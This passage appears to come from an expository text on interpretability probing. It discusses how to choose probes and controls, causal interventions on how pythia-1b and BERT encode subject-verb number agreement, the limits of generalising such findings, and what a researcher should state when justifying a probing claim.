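| The value path of one attention head | σ(u·W_V x + c), with the head's own W_V | Random matrices of the same size in place of W_V | The head can pass on number in a form that a weighted sum can read |
| One MLP | σ(u·MLP(x) + c), with the MLP's own weights or new ones | An arbitrary label for each noun | With its own weights, the MLP's output contains number in linear form; with new weights, such an MLP could learn to extract it |
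| All the remaining layers | The rest of the network, with its own weights | Changes of the same size that leave number alone | The choice of verb depends on number in these activations |
| An outside classifier | Whatever the classifier can compute | A classifier that reads the text but not the activations | This classifier can identify number in similar data |

The value path reduces 2,048 activations to 256, so a probe on all 2,048 could succeed with information that the head discards. Putting W_V inside the probe prevents this. The control, a random reduction to 256 dimensions, is necessary because it might also preserve grammatical number. If it does, a high score with W_V would not show that this head is specialised for number. A high score also would not show that the head attends to the subject or that any later component reads its output.

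Yao and colleagues tested those steps by intervening on the model. They measured its preference for the correct verb as the log of the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's, which averaged 3.48. When they replaced the output of head 7 in layer 13 with its average, the preference fell to 1.15. They then found a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that had about the same effect. Replacing only the component along that direction with its average reduced the preference to 1.01, while doing the same to the other 255 dimensions left it at 3.64. For this reader, a linear probe is therefore a good model of how information about grammatical number is passed on, although the probe's direction may differ from the one the head uses.

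For an MLP, the choice between keeping its own weights and training new ones matters much more. In pythia-1b, the first matrix of an MLP has about 16.8 million weights, and Yao and colleagues used only 400 pairs of sentences to find the parts of the network involved in agreement. A new MLP trained on so few examples could memorise arbitrary labels, so its success would mean little without a control. If the MLP keeps its own weights, the researcher trains only about 2,000 parameters. A linear probe on x is a useful comparison, because grammatical number may already have been just as easy to read before the MLP.

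If the question is about a single MLP neuron, a linear probe on x already has the right form. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found that one attention head in a Gemma model wrote the subject's number along a single direction, and that later MLP neurons read it from that direction to promote the correct verb.

The probe's training data should also reflect what these neurons distinguish. In pythia-1b, the neurons that process the subject's number respond strongly to plural nouns but only about as weakly to singular nouns as to words that are not nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found a similar asymmetry in the smaller Pythia-70m in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. Removing features that mark plural nouns made the model produce singular verbs, while removing those that mark singular nouns had less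 effect. The models may mark plurals and treat everything else as the default. A probe trained only on singular and plural nouns would miss this, because it never has to distinguish a singular noun from a word with no number.

A newly trained copy of the rest of the network would be too large a probe, for the reasons Pimentel and colleagues give. If the copy keeps the network's own weights, it is a single fixed function and there is nothing to train. The researcher can instead change the grammatical number encoded in the activations and see whether the verb changes. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this in BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, removing every direction from which a linear probe could read number. Removing number from the subject made BERT worse at choosing verbs only when it was done at layer 8 or earlier. In later layers, a linear probe could still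 read the noun's number almost perfectly, although BERT no longer needed it there.

The same experiment shows that an intervention can easily miss a feature. BERT represents number along different directions for nouns and for verbs. When Lasri and colleagues removed the verb directions from the subject noun's representation, BERT's accuracy did not drop. A researcher who had trained the probe on verbs might have wrongly concluded that BERT does not use the subject's number.

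They also found that blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, while blocking attention from every word to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words, so testing only the direct path would underestimate the subject's importance. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) reports that changing the linear encoding of number alters BERT's choice of verb in predictable ways. This is good evidence that BERT's remaining layers depend on that linear encoding, even though the layers are nonlinear.

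A probe used as an outside classifier doesn't have to match how the model itself reads the feature. If an engineer wants to flag plural subjects in a large set of documents, a linear classifier may be a good choice because it takes little compute, needs few labelled examples or is easy to inspect, but an MLP that works better on new data is equally legitimate. The engineer should also check that the activations are worth using at all, since a program that looks for nouns ending in "s" might do almost as well.

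### How far a result extends

The result for one head in pythia-1b does not apply to language models in general. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) found no single attention head strongly responsible for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports a circuit that computes the subject's number within one block of GPT-2 Small, but in a deeper model it reports no circuit whose removal substantially harmed agreement, perhaps because several circuits compute number redundantly. Some of the disagreement between these studies may come from their different methods rather than from the models.

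The result does not even hold throughout pythia-1b's training. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information about number. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important. The model's accuracy was 99 per cent at step 2,000 and 95 per cent at the end, so this change could not be seen from its behaviour. A claim about a particular reader should therefore also name the version of the model.

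Claims also differ in what they are meant to explain. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrate them with subject-verb agreement. One study might claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically, another that it first finds the subject and then its number, and a third that particular neurons encode that number. A successful probe supports only part of the third claim and does not establish the order of steps in the second.

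### What to state in a justification

A researcher who uses a probe to support a claim about usability should state:

- The reader: which component, brain area or classifier the claim concerns, and whether its weights can change.
- The inputs: which units and positions the reader receives, and after what processing. The probe should not receive more.
- The function family: which operations the probe may perform, including any after the weighted sum, and why each restriction suits the reader.
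- The training data: how many examples there are, what the labels mean and how the test examples differ from the training examples.
- The control: which shortcut could explain the score, and how well a probe does with that shortcut alone.
- The causal test: what the researcher changed and what effect followed. Without such a test, the claim should stop at usability.
- The scope: the model and its version, the layer, the feature and the dataset to which the result applies.
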